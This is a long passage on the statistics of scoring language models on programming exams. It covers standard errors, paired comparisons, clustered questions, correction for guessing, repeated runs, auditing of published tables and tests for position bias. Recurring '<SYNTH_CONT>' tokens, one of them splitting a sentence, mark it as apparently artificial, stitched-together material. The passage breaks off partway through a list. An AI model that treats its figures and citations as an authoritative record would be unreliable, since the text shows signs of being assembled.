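These scores are now out of date. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) gave 13 models 60 short code-tracing questions of the kind used in first programming courses, half four-option and half true/false. Six commercial models (Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) answered all 60 correctly. Seven open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters scored between 83.3% and 100%. Claude Fable 5 wrote the questions, so they may have been easier for other recent models than questions written by a teacher.

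Other recent exams are harder or cover different material. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) tested 60 models on 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reached the required 65% on every exam. In *TREAT* (2025), models predict the inputs or outputs of code. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the Java tasks, while GPT-3.5 was in a group that often scored below 50%.

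The year on a paper can mislead readers about the age of the models in it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) reports 79.9% for GPT-5, 78.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71.7% for Grok 4 and 71.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 433 engineering questions. The tests date from October 2025, so the results don't describe the best models of late 2026. The Tel Aviv paper is dated April 2025, but its versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are from the summer of 2024. A table of scores should therefore give the exact model version and the date of the run, not just the year of publication.

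### How much luck there is in a score

An exam is a sample of the questions that the examiner could have asked. With a different sample, the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. The *standard error* estimates the typical size of that difference:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). GPT-4 answered 446 of 530 questions correctly, so *p* is 0.8415 and the standard error is √(0.8415 × 0.1585 / 530), or about 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of *p*, from about 81% to 87%.

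This interval is useful for estimating how GPT-4 would do on similar questions. A teacher who only wants to know whether GPT-4 passes this particular exam doesn't need it, because the teacher isn't treating the exam's questions as a sample from a larger set. The teacher's uncertainty is about whether GPT-4 would give the same answers if it took the exam again.

Chance has a large effect on scores from short exams. GPT-4 answered 27 of 35 questions correctly on the final test of Python Essentials 1, a score of 77.1% with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 91%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many questions.

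The formula doesn't work for perfect scores. For 60 correct answers out of 60, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still miss the next question. It is better to calculate how low the true accuracy could be without making a perfect score very surprising. A model with a true accuracy of 95.1% would still get 60 out of 60 about one time in twenty. Each of Yeltekin's six perfect scores is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, and the scores can't show which of the six models is best.

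### Comparing two models on the same questions

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, and a comparison should use that. Savelka counted 125 questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong and GPT-4 got right, and 26 where the reverse happened. The other two cells of the table follow from the totals:

| | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 right | 321 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 wrong | 125 | 58 |

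The models were both right or both wrong on 379 questions, which don't help show which model is better. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the 151 questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. If the models were equally good, those 151 would split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 125 to 26 would happen by luck less than once in a trillion times. The test rules out luck as the explanation, but the prompt also changed between the two models and could account for some of the difference.

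To find the size of the lead, let *b* and *c* be the two counts of differing questions:

standard error of the lead = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

With 125, 26 and 530, the standard error is 2.2 points. GPT-4 leads by 99 questions, or 18.7 points, with an interval from 14.4 to 22.9. If the researchers had given each model a different set of 530 questions, the interval would have been 13.6 to 23.8. They would have needed over 40% more questions per model to match the precision of the paired comparison.

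Pairing narrows the interval more when two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. In the Iranian exams, GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.5 points, with a paired interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Combining the models' separate intervals, as if they had taken different exams, would give a margin of about 4.8 points on each side instead of 2.8. An unpaired comparison would need nearly three times as many questions to reach the smaller margin. The paired interval still includes zero, so it doesn't establish that either model is better.

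The common shortcut of checking whether two intervals overlap can miss a real difference, as it does on the same data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval (74.8% to 81.9%) overlaps slightly with Grok 4's (67.9% to 75.4%), but Gemini's paired lead is 6.7 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 10.1, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad compared four models, which makes six pairs. The more pairs a researcher tests, the likelier it is that one of them looks different by luck. They used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were really equal.)

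Paired counts also show when the evidence for a claim is weak. Savelka concludes that GPT-4 improves on GPT-3.5 reliably across all kinds of question. On the 23 true/false questions with code, GPT-4 correctly answered six that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but missed three that GPT-3.5 got right. Nine tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as six to three about half the time. GPT-4 may well be better at these questions, but the sample is too small to show it.

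### Questions that share a snippet of code

All these formulas assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Programming exams often break this assumption by asking several questions about one program. *How well does GPT-3.5 perform on course assignments from the TU Delft* (Segers, 2023) describes exam questions about Java code bases of more than 50 lines. If a model misreads one class in such a program, that single mistake can lose it the marks for every question that involves the class.

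A rough correction uses the *effective number of questions*:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of questions per snippet and *r* is the correlation between a model's results on questions about the same snippet, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). Suppose an exam has 100 questions, five on each of 20 snippets, and *r* is 0.3. The effective number of questions is 100 / 2.2, or about 45, and the standard error is about 1.5 times what the simple formula gives.

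The Iranian exams also show the effect, but their questions came in pairs because each model answered every question once in Persian and once in English, for 866 answers in total. If those answers were independent, GPT-5's 79.9% would have an interval from 77.2% to 82.6%. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad instead kept the two versions of each question together when computing the interval and got 76.6% to 83.1%, which is about as wide as the interval from 570 independent answers would be.

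They used a *cluster bootstrap*, which works equally well for snippets. A program draws whole snippets at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the real exam, and takes all the questions for each. It calculates the accuracy on this artificial exam and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The results file needs only one extra column, which identifies the snippet each question uses.

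### The chance score and the correction for guessing

The *chance score* is the accuracy that random guessing would produce. It is 25% for questions with four options and 50% for true/false questions. If the number of options varies, the chance score is the average, across all questions, of one divided by the number of options. Gabay and colleagues calculated a chance score of 28% for the multiple-choice questions from Tel Aviv.

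Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random. With *c* as the chance score, its accuracy is then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For GPT-4o, (0.567 − 0.28) / 0.72 is about 0.40. Here are the four models in the study:

| Model | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
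| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 39.9% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 31.0% | 4.2% |
| Mathstral 7B | 21.9% | −8.4% |

The correction never changes the order of models on one exam. It is useful for comparing exams with different chance scores, and for seeing how little of a low score may be above chance. Guessing would produce nearly all of LLaMA's 31%, even though that score is about half of Claude's.

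The corrected figure is only a rough estimate of the share of questions that a model knows. A model that rules out two of four options and then guesses gets about half of such questions right, and the formula counts some of those marks as knowledge and the rest as luck. Distractors that match common mistakes lower the figure, because a model that falls for them does worse than one that guesses at random. Some teachers apply the same correction by deducting a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer, which is a third of a mark when there are four options.

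A negative value, like Mathstral's, needs an explanation. A model that knew nothing about data structures but always named a valid option should score about 28%. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 170 multiple-choice questions, each asked five times under two prompts. If Mathstral had guessed but repeated its guess every time, it would score this low by chance about once in 25 attempts. If its guesses varied from run to run, chance would almost never produce a score this low.

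It is more likely that Mathstral lost points because of the format of its replies. Gabay and colleagues required an exact match with the number of the correct option, so a reply in any other form would score zero. If about 22% of Mathstral's replies had no number that could be matched and the rest were random guesses, its score would be 21.9%. The model could also have chosen well-written distractors, or too often chosen an option number that was rarely correct. Reading 50 of its replies would probably show which explanation is right. Until someone does, the score is weak evidence about what Mathstral knows.

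### Scores by kind of question

A total can hide large differences between kinds of question. These are GPT-4's results on the Python questions:

| Kind | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 13 of 23 (56.5%) |
| Identify the true or false statement | 35 of 44 (79.5%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |
| Finish the statement | 56 of 56 (100%) | 25 of 27 (92.6%) |
| Fill in the blank | | 12 of 13 (92.3%) |
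| Predict the output | | 86 of 110 (78.2%) |
| Other | 43 of 47 (91.5%) | 139 of 159 (87.4%) |
| Total | 157 of 172 (91.3%) | 291 of 358 (81.3%) |

GPT-4 answered 13 of the 23 true/false questions with code correctly, while random guessing would get about 11 or 12. Its score corrected for guessing is 13%. But the 95% interval for its uncorrected accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%, so GPT-4 could be guessing or could usually get these questions right. The 110 output questions are much better evidence. GPT-3 got 28 of them right, GPT-3.5 got 53 and GPT-4 got 86.

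GPT-4 scored 10 points lower on questions with code than on questions without, and the interval for this difference is roughly 4 to 16 points. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the code may not be the cause, because the two groups contain different questions. A question about what `pip` is for may be easier than one about a nested loop, for students as well as for models. Savelka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

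The mix of question kinds can't explain the gap by itself. If the four kinds that appear in both columns had the same proportions among questions with code as among those without, GPT-4 would score 78.0% on the questions of those kinds with code, and the gap would grow to 13 points. This adjustment doesn't account for differences in difficulty within each kind. Measuring those differences requires students' results on the same questions, or pairs of questions that test the same idea with and without code.

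GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at questions with code, but measured by odds, it had improved about as much at questions without code. GPT-4 got 157 questions without code right and 15 wrong, which is odds of 10.5 to 1. That is 2.4 times its odds on questions with code, which were 4.3 to 1. The ratio is also 2.4 for GPT-3.5, and it is 2.7 for GPT-3. The gap in percentage points between the two kinds of question was 24 for GPT-3 and 18 for GPT-3.5, which makes newer models seem to be catching up on code in particular, but this is mostly because percentages have little room to rise near 100%.

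The Iranian exams contain a similar gap, which Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad traced to questions that depend on a figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.9% on computer engineering and 63.7% on electrical engineering, but 61% of the electrical questions depended on a figure, compared with 23% of the computer questions. On electrical questions without a figure, Claude scored 80.1%. When the researchers allowed for figures in a statistical model of all four systems, the disadvantage of electrical engineering disappeared. The figure questions may also have been harder in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that reading diagrams caused the whole gap.

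Sorting mistakes by cause can be more informative than sorting questions by wording. Savelka and colleagues did this for the 67 questions with code that GPT-4 missed:

| Apparent cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| Several steps of reasoning went wrong or interfered with each other | 19 |
| Answers varied or contradicted each other | 14 |
| The question was ambiguous | 13 |
| GPT-4 answered according to what the code seemed meant to do | 13 |
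| Wrong only at temperature 0 | 8 |

In one question from the fourth group, the line that prints the result is commented out, but GPT-4 answered as if it were active. The researchers inferred the causes of the errors partly from GPT-4's explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answers. These counts are therefore more useful as suggestions for new test questions than as measurements.

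### Partial credit

On questions with several correct options, the Carnegie Mellon studies gave no marks for a partly correct answer, while Ul Haq and Cabot gave half the marks when a model found one of two correct options.

The scoring rule changes the chance score as well as the model's score. Suppose a question has five options, two of them correct, and a model picks two at random. It picks both correct options one time in ten, so the chance score is 10% if only complete answers count. If each correct option earns half a mark, the chance score is 40%. A score of 50% is therefore 40 points above chance under the first rule but only 10 points above chance under the second.

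Partial credit also needs a rule about extra options. If a script only counts the correct options in a reply, a model can get full marks by listing every option. Ul Haq and Cabot's prompt gave the number of options to select, which reduces this risk, but the script should still give no marks to a reply that lists too many.

Their exams also give more marks to some questions than to others, so the final percentage is a share of marks rather than of questions. A model could pass by doing well on a few questions that carry many marks. For comparisons between models, it helps to publish the share of questions answered correctly alongside the official mark.

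Counting passed exams throws away even more information. A model with a 97% chance of passing each of 30 exams will pass all 30 only about 40% of the time, so there may be no real difference between GPT-5, which passed all 30, and GPT-5 mini, which passed 29.

### Repeated runs and majority scoring

Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so many researchers ask each question several times. Gabay and colleagues asked each one five times and scored the results in two ways. The *average* is the share of all replies that were correct. Under *majority scoring*, a question counts as correct if at least three of its five replies were correct.

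| Questions and model | Average | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, GPT-4o | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Multiple-choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Short answer, GPT-4o | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Short answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.3% | 46.7% |

Majority scoring raised the multiple-choice scores and lowered the others. Taking the majority of five runs raises the expected score on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. For example, if a model gets a question right in 60% of runs, it will be right in at least three of five runs 68% of the time. If it gets the question right in 40% of runs, the figure is 32%.

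Which score to report depends on how people will use the model. A student who asks each question once can expect the average score, while one who asks five times and takes the most common answer can expect something close to the majority score. A paper shouldn't compare one model's majority score with another's average.

Asking 170 questions ten times produces 1,700 replies but still samples only 170 questions. Treating the replies as independent would give GPT-4o's score of 56.7% a margin of error of 2.4 points, when the real margin could be as large as 7.4. The safe method is to average the runs for each question and then calculate the standard error from those 170 averages.

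A model's accuracy can also stay nearly constant across runs while its answers to individual questions change. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each general-knowledge and medical question ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B averaged 64.5% on general knowledge, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points between runs. Yet it gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on only 79% of the questions. Its accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Three larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, were consistent on 96% to 99% of questions at the same temperature.

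Stronger models' answers can also change with the wording of a question. GPT-5 scored 80.6% on the Iranian exams in English and 79.2% in Persian, but it got 34 questions right only in English and 28 right only in Persian. This inconsistency matters more than the total score to a student who wants help with one question.

### Second tries after a wrong answer

A second try inflates the score if the examiner offers it only when the first answer is wrong. Segers tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on courses from the computer science degree at Delft University of Technology. After each wrong answer, Segers told the model so and asked it to retry. On multiple-choice questions, 52% of these second answers were correct.

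The examiner has given away information here, since the model now knows that one option is wrong. With four options, a pure guesser would get 25% on the first try and a third of the rest on the second, for a total of 50%. In general, if *r* is the share of retries that succeed,

score with retries = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

ChatGPT scored 61% on the multiple-choice exams of the object-oriented programming course. Segers doesn't state whether this score includes retries, but it probably doesn't. If it did, the 52% retry rate would imply a first-try score of only about 19%, below the chance score of 25%. If 61% is the first-try score, adding retries at that rate would raise it to 81%.

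Retrying only the wrong answers also hides the fact that the same message can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Segers once told ChatGPT that a correct answer was wrong, and it switched to an incorrect one. A fair test of whether a model can correct itself would send the same neutral message, such as "Please check your answer", after every reply and count both the errors the model fixes and the correct answers it abandons.

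Retries are reasonable when students get them too, as in the Carnegie Mellon programming projects, where automatic feedback raised GPT-4's score from 71.7% to 83.4%. The model should get only one try on an exam that students answer once.

### Auditing a published table

The Python-course papers contain several totals that don't agree, most of which readers can find by adding up the reported scores. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-4*, GPT-3.5's three course scores add up to 341 correct answers, but its scores by question type add up to 347. The paired comparison starts from 183 mistakes, which is consistent with 347 correct answers. The difference of about one percentage point may come from a second run or a change in marking, and it is far too small to affect the conclusion that GPT-4 was better.

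GPT-4's scores by kind of question add up to 448, like its course scores, and not to the printed 446. The paired counts make it possible to locate the two extra answers. For each kind, GPT-3.5's correct answers plus the errors that GPT-4 fixed, minus its new errors, should equal GPT-4's correct answers. This works for every kind except two:

| Kind | GPT-3.5 right | Fixed | New errors | Expected | Printed |
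|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the statement, without code | 27 | 11 | 4 | 34 | 35 |
| Other, with code | 106 | 38 | 6 | 138 | 139 |

Someone with the original results would only have to look at these two groups to find the discrepancy.

The count of questions with code is a bigger problem. The paper by Savelka and colleagues gives two counts, 323 and 358, so 35 questions moved between the groups. If GPT-4 did as well on those 35 as on the other questions with code, moving them would shrink the gap between its scores with and without code from 10 points to about 8. If it got all 35 right, the gap would be 13.5 points, and if it got them all wrong, it would do better with code than without. Neither extreme is likely, but we would need the list of labels to know what happened.

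Percentages are also worth recalculating. The same paper prints 53.2% next to 27 out of 50, which is actually 54%. The later papers give 25 out of 47 for this group, which is 53.2%, so the first table apparently mixes two versions of the categories. *Thrilled by Your Progress!* reports GPT-4's score on one set of tests as 64 out of 81, or 79.0%, in the table but as 77.8% at one point in the text.

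A percentage can reveal a sample size that a paper leaves out, because the number of correct answers must be whole. Gabay and colleagues' multiple-choice scores of 56.71%, 61.53% and 21.94% correspond to 964, 1,046 and 373 correct out of 1,700 replies, which implies that there were 170 questions. The short-answer scores fit 15 questions, half of the remaining 30, which agrees with the statement that the researchers graded half of the short-answer questions by hand. The drop from 46.7% to 43.3% under majority scoring is therefore based on very few questions.

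Some discrepancies change what a reader would conclude. The Tel Aviv paper's results section gives LLaMA 31.0% on multiple-choice questions, slightly above chance. Its introduction gives 27.9%, which is no better than guessing, and presents it as a score on short-answer questions, although the results section excludes LLaMA from those.

Researchers can spare readers this work by publishing a file with one row for each question, model and run. Each row needs the question's kind and snippet, the keyed option, the extracted option and the mark. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad released their recorded answers, answer keys and analysis code, so anyone can recalculate their tables or run a paired comparison that they didn't.

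## Checking for position bias and answers guessable from the options

A model can get a question right without working out the answer, either because it favours the letter that happens to be correct or because the wording of the options reveals which one is right. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many marks came from either source. Measuring this requires extra runs, some with the options reordered and some with the question removed.

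### Moving the correct option

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option for its label or place rather than its content. Manh and colleagues tested for it on CodeMMLU's 164 code completion questions, which come from HumanEval. They ran the whole set four times, putting every correct option at A in the first run, then at B, C and D. A model that chose only by content would score the same in all four runs.

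| Model | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 0.0% | 90.2% | 14.0% | 0.6% | 26.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 1.2% | 93.9% | 15.9% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 1.2% | 82.3% | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 81.1% | 85.4% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.3% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |

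Suppose a model ignores the text of the options and answers B 90% of the time. It will score 90% when B is always correct, and its scores when A, C or D is always correct will add up to 10%. For any model that ignores the option text, the four scores add up to 100% and average 25%. CodeLlama-7B-Python's scores add up to 104.9%, so its 90.2% when B is always correct comes almost entirely from a habit of answering B. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct has a similar habit with C.

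DeepSeek-Coder-33B's scores add up to 214.6%, so the content of the options clearly affects its choices. But it hardly ever got a question right when the answer was A. If it was avoiding A, the other three scores slightly overstate its ability, because it had one fewer wrong option to choose from.

Eight of the 17 models in the experiment scored below 10% when the correct option was placed at A. These models may avoid that letter, but a script that failed to parse replies of "A" would produce the same result. Counting the parse failures in each of the four runs would show which explanation is right.

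The stronger models had smaller gaps. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest when the correct option was A, but Claude 3 Opus scored highest when it was D. If the four runs had each used a different set of 164 questions, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst scores of a model like GPT-4o. The runs used the same questions, which reduces the effect of chance, so GPT-4o's 10-point gap is probably at least partly real.

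### How an uneven key rewards a habit

A model's score on an exam depends on how often each letter is correct. If *w* is the share of questions with the correct option at a given letter and *s* is the model's accuracy there, then

score = *w*_A × *s*_A + *w*_B × *s*_B + *w*_C × *s*_C + *w*_D × *s*_D

Here is what three of the models would score if one letter were correct in 40% of questions and the others in 20% each:

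| Model | Even key | 40% at A | 40% at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 26.2% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 53.7% | 43.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 76.1% | 75.6% |

With the key that favours B, CodeLlama-7B-Python appears to know something about code, although it is still just answering B.

Real answer keys often use some letters more than others. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, where A is correct 28.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on a large part of this exam without seeing any of the questions. Nearly all of that score came from answering A, which it did on 92% of items.

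Researchers who have a language model write an exam should shuffle the options before using it, because models tend to favor certain positions for the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that Llama models tend to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all of them put it at D too rarely.

### How much position bias remains

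*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models on about 14,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst letter, with any separate thinking mode switched off.

| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
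| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With this many questions, chance explains less than a point of each gap. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually shrank the gap, but GPT-5.2's gap was largest under a prompt that asked for reasoning. Under the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, though the Chinese test used only 1,425 questions. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no position bias with its thinking mode on.

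*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) covers the LSAT, a US law school admission test. Shuffling the options on 1,037 questions moved the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.1 points each. The strongest models changed their answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. Small models changed theirs on 25% to 30%, but gained about as many marks as they lost. The paper concludes that the small models were answering erratically rather than favouring certain positions.

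That conclusion doesn't follow, because a shuffle leaves the key about as balanced as it was before. CodeLlama-7B-Python would score roughly 26% before and after one, despite answering B nearly every time. Comparing two shuffled runs shows whether individual answers are stable, but it takes a run with every correct option at the same letter to expose a preference for that letter. (For models that score 98% in both orders, the distinction hardly matters, since there are too few wrong answers for a strong habit to hide in.)

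MMLU contains only a few programming questions, and the law school test has none. Position bias is probably small for a current reasoning model taking a programming exam in English. But a strong model that answers without a thinking mode could still have a gap of 8 points, and checking for one takes little effort.

### Scoring over several orders

There are several ways to deal with position bias, and they cost different amounts.

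1. **Shuffle once.** Put each question's options in a random order, save that order, and confirm that each letter is correct about equally often. This costs nothing extra and stops an uneven key from rewarding a habit. Each individual mark still depends on where the correct option landed.
2. **Rotate.** Ask each four-option question four times, moving the last option to the front each time: ABCD, DABC, CDAB, BCDA. Every option then appears once in every position. Report accuracy separately for each position of the correct option.
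3. **Average.** Take the share of all these replies that are correct.
4. **Take a majority.** Count a question as correct if the model got it right in more than half of the orders.
5. **Require every order.** Count a question as correct only if the model got it right in all of them.

Some options can't move freely. The letters in "Both A and C" have to be updated when the options they refer to move, and "none of the above" should stay last.

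The following invented results are for five questions, each asked with its options in four different orders. The second column gives the position of the correct option in the original exam.

| Question | Original position | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | C | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | A | right | right | right | wrong |
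| 4 | B | right | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | A | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

In the original order, the model gets all five questions right and scores 100%. Suppose a single shuffle moves the correct options to C, A, D, B and C. The model then misses questions 3 and 5 and scores 60%. Over all orders, it gives 15 correct answers out of 20, an average of 75%. Majority scoring gives 80%, and requiring a correct answer in every order gives 40%.

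The average is the best estimate of what the model would score on an exam with a balanced key. The strictest score is useful for finding the questions a model can answer reliably, but its chance score is lower. Random guessing gets a four-option question right in all four orders only 0.4% of the time, and a model that always answers A never does. The strictest score also falls as the number of orders grows. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right each time will be right in all four rotations 81% of the time, but in all 24 possible orders only 29% of the time. A report should therefore state how many orders it used.

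Answers can also vary between runs when nothing has changed. To measure this variation, the researcher can ask every question four times with the options in their original order. Only the variation beyond this baseline comes from moving the options.

### Flips, leans and stable mistakes

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) separates two factors that a single measure of position bias combines. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option when the options are reordered. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the option letters.

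A question with a stable answer can't make the totals uneven, because over a full rotation its chosen option appears once at each letter. All the unevenness comes from the questions that flip, which gives an exact formula:

spread of all answers over the letters = flip rate × positional skew

Both the spread and the skew are standard deviations of the letters' shares. For example, one model might flip on 80% of questions and put 30% of those answers on A, while another flips on 10% and puts 65% of those answers on A. If the remaining answers are divided evenly among the letters, both models choose A in 29% of all replies. The first model's answers are unstable on most of the exam, while the second has a strong bias toward A that shows on a few questions.

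One way to correct for position bias is to estimate how much a model favours each letter and divide that preference out of the probabilities. Another is to ask each question with the options in their original order and in reverse, multiply each option's two probabilities and pick the option with the largest product. Ok and colleagues tried both on open models, using first-token probabilities. Without correction, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on the letter of the correct option. Dividing out the preference with a method called PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points, and multiplying the probabilities reduced it to 8.2. Only multiplying the probabilities made answers noticeably more stable.

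The repair also stabilised some wrong answers. Suppose that in the running example a model gives "runtime error", the correct answer, a probability of 0.5 and 8.0 a probability of 0.4. With the order reversed, it gives them 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying each answer's two probabilities gives 0.15 for "runtime error" and 0.24 for 8.0, so the repaired answer is wrong in both orders, whereas the original was wrong in only one. Across the models and benchmarks, the repair raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions answered wrongly in every order by 6.2 points. Evaluations should therefore always report accuracy alongside a stability score.

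### Scores that include consistency

Some researchers build consistency into the score. *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving credit for answers that stay correct when the options are reordered, the labels change and the question becomes true/false. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) uses 26 versions of each five-option medical question. Some only shuffle the options, while others add "none of the above" or pair the correct option with a single distractor.

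GPT-4o answered 85% of the original questions correctly, and 73% correctly in every version. Two small medical models dropped much further on the same measures, MedLlama3 from 74% to 18% and BioMedical Llama3 from 73% to 31%. These two models were only one point apart on the original questions, but 13 points apart when they had to answer every version correctly.

Cavalin and colleagues combine the two figures into one:

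adjusted score = accuracy × (1 − (accuracy − share correct in every version))

This formula can give the luckier of two runs a lower adjusted score, even when the model and its consistency are the same. In the five-question example, the share correct in every order is 40%. Starting from the original order's 100%, the adjusted score is 1 × (1 − 0.6), or 40%. Starting from the shuffled order's 60%, it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2), or 48%. Publishing the two original figures side by side is clearer.

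The meaning of a consistency score also depends on what changed between versions. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven versions of medical questions, including one with no options. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the versions but got only 58.0% of questions right in all seven. Part of that gap exists because some versions are harder, not because of position bias.

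### Removing the letters

If the option letters cause part of the problem, researchers can remove them. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) replaced the letters with dashes and asked models to reply with the full text of their choice. A second, small model then matched each reply to the option closest in meaning.

To test how models answer when knowledge can't help, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions whose text and options were random words, and chose the correct options at random. Guessing should score 25%. With ordinary letters as option labels and five solved examples, some models scored above 95%. When the researchers moved the correct options to one letter, they did the same in the solved examples, so a model could succeed by copying the pattern. A zero-shot exam avoids this problem because it has no solved examples. An exam that includes them should spread their correct answers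 across the letters.

Using dashes and full-text replies lowered each model's median score on the nonsense questions by 12.5 to 52 points. On real benchmarks, it cut the variance between option orders to about a third and hardly changed average accuracy. All 13 models were open, with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

On programming exams, this method needs an exact comparison for options that are code or output, because software that compares meanings may treat `num < 0` and `num <= 0` as equivalent. The options also still need to be rotated, since one of them comes first even without letters.

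### How options give the answer away

Rotating the options does nothing about clues in their content, which move with them. The Carnegie Mellon questions contain several kinds.

**One option is unlike the rest.** In the running example, three options are numbers and the fourth is "The code causes a runtime error", which is correct. If an exam includes that option only when it is the answer, a test taker can learn to pick it whenever it appears.

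**Some options can't work.** One question asks how to complete a `with` line that opens a file. Option C contains `open "myfile"`, which isn't valid Python. Option B, `"myfile" in open as file:`, is grammatical but fails when run. A model can therefore choose option A by elimination, without considering what the program is for. CodeMMLU avoids this problem in its code completion and repair questions by keeping only distractors that run.

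**Two options mean the same thing.** The options for the function that detects negative numbers are `not (num > 0)`, `num > 0`, `num <= 0` and `num < 0`. The first and third are equivalent, so if only one option is correct, neither can be correct. A guesser who notices this has a 50% chance of choosing the right answer instead of 25%.

Some questions can be answered from the options alone because only one option differs in truth from the rest. One question asks for the false statement and lists three true statements about Python's modules, along with the claim that JSON can represent every Python data structure. Someone who knows Python can pick out the false claim without reading the question. That takes knowledge of Python, so being guessable from the options isn't always a fault.

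**Length and wording.** Question writers often make the correct option longer to keep it accurate, or repeat words from the stem in it. The word-overlap baseline that Savelka and colleagues ran on the 530 questions tests for these clues. It measures overlap by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and picks the longest option in a tie.

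The rule got 124 questions right, or 23.4%. If every question except the 48 true/false ones had four options, random guessing would score about 27%, so the rule doesn't help on these exams. The result gives little evidence about length, because the rule used length only to break ties.

The option that overlaps most with the stem can be wrong. One question asks what `assert var == 0` does. The correct answer is B, that it will stop the program when `var != 0`. Option D, that it will stop the program when `var == 0`, repeats more of the stem, so the baseline's rule favours it. The model text-davinci-003 also answered D.

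### Running the exam without the questions

A test for one known clue will miss all the others. An *options-only test* is broader, because the model sees the options but not the question and can use any clue it finds. To run one:

1. Remove the whole stem, including the code. Keep the options, and tell the model that the question is hidden and it should guess.
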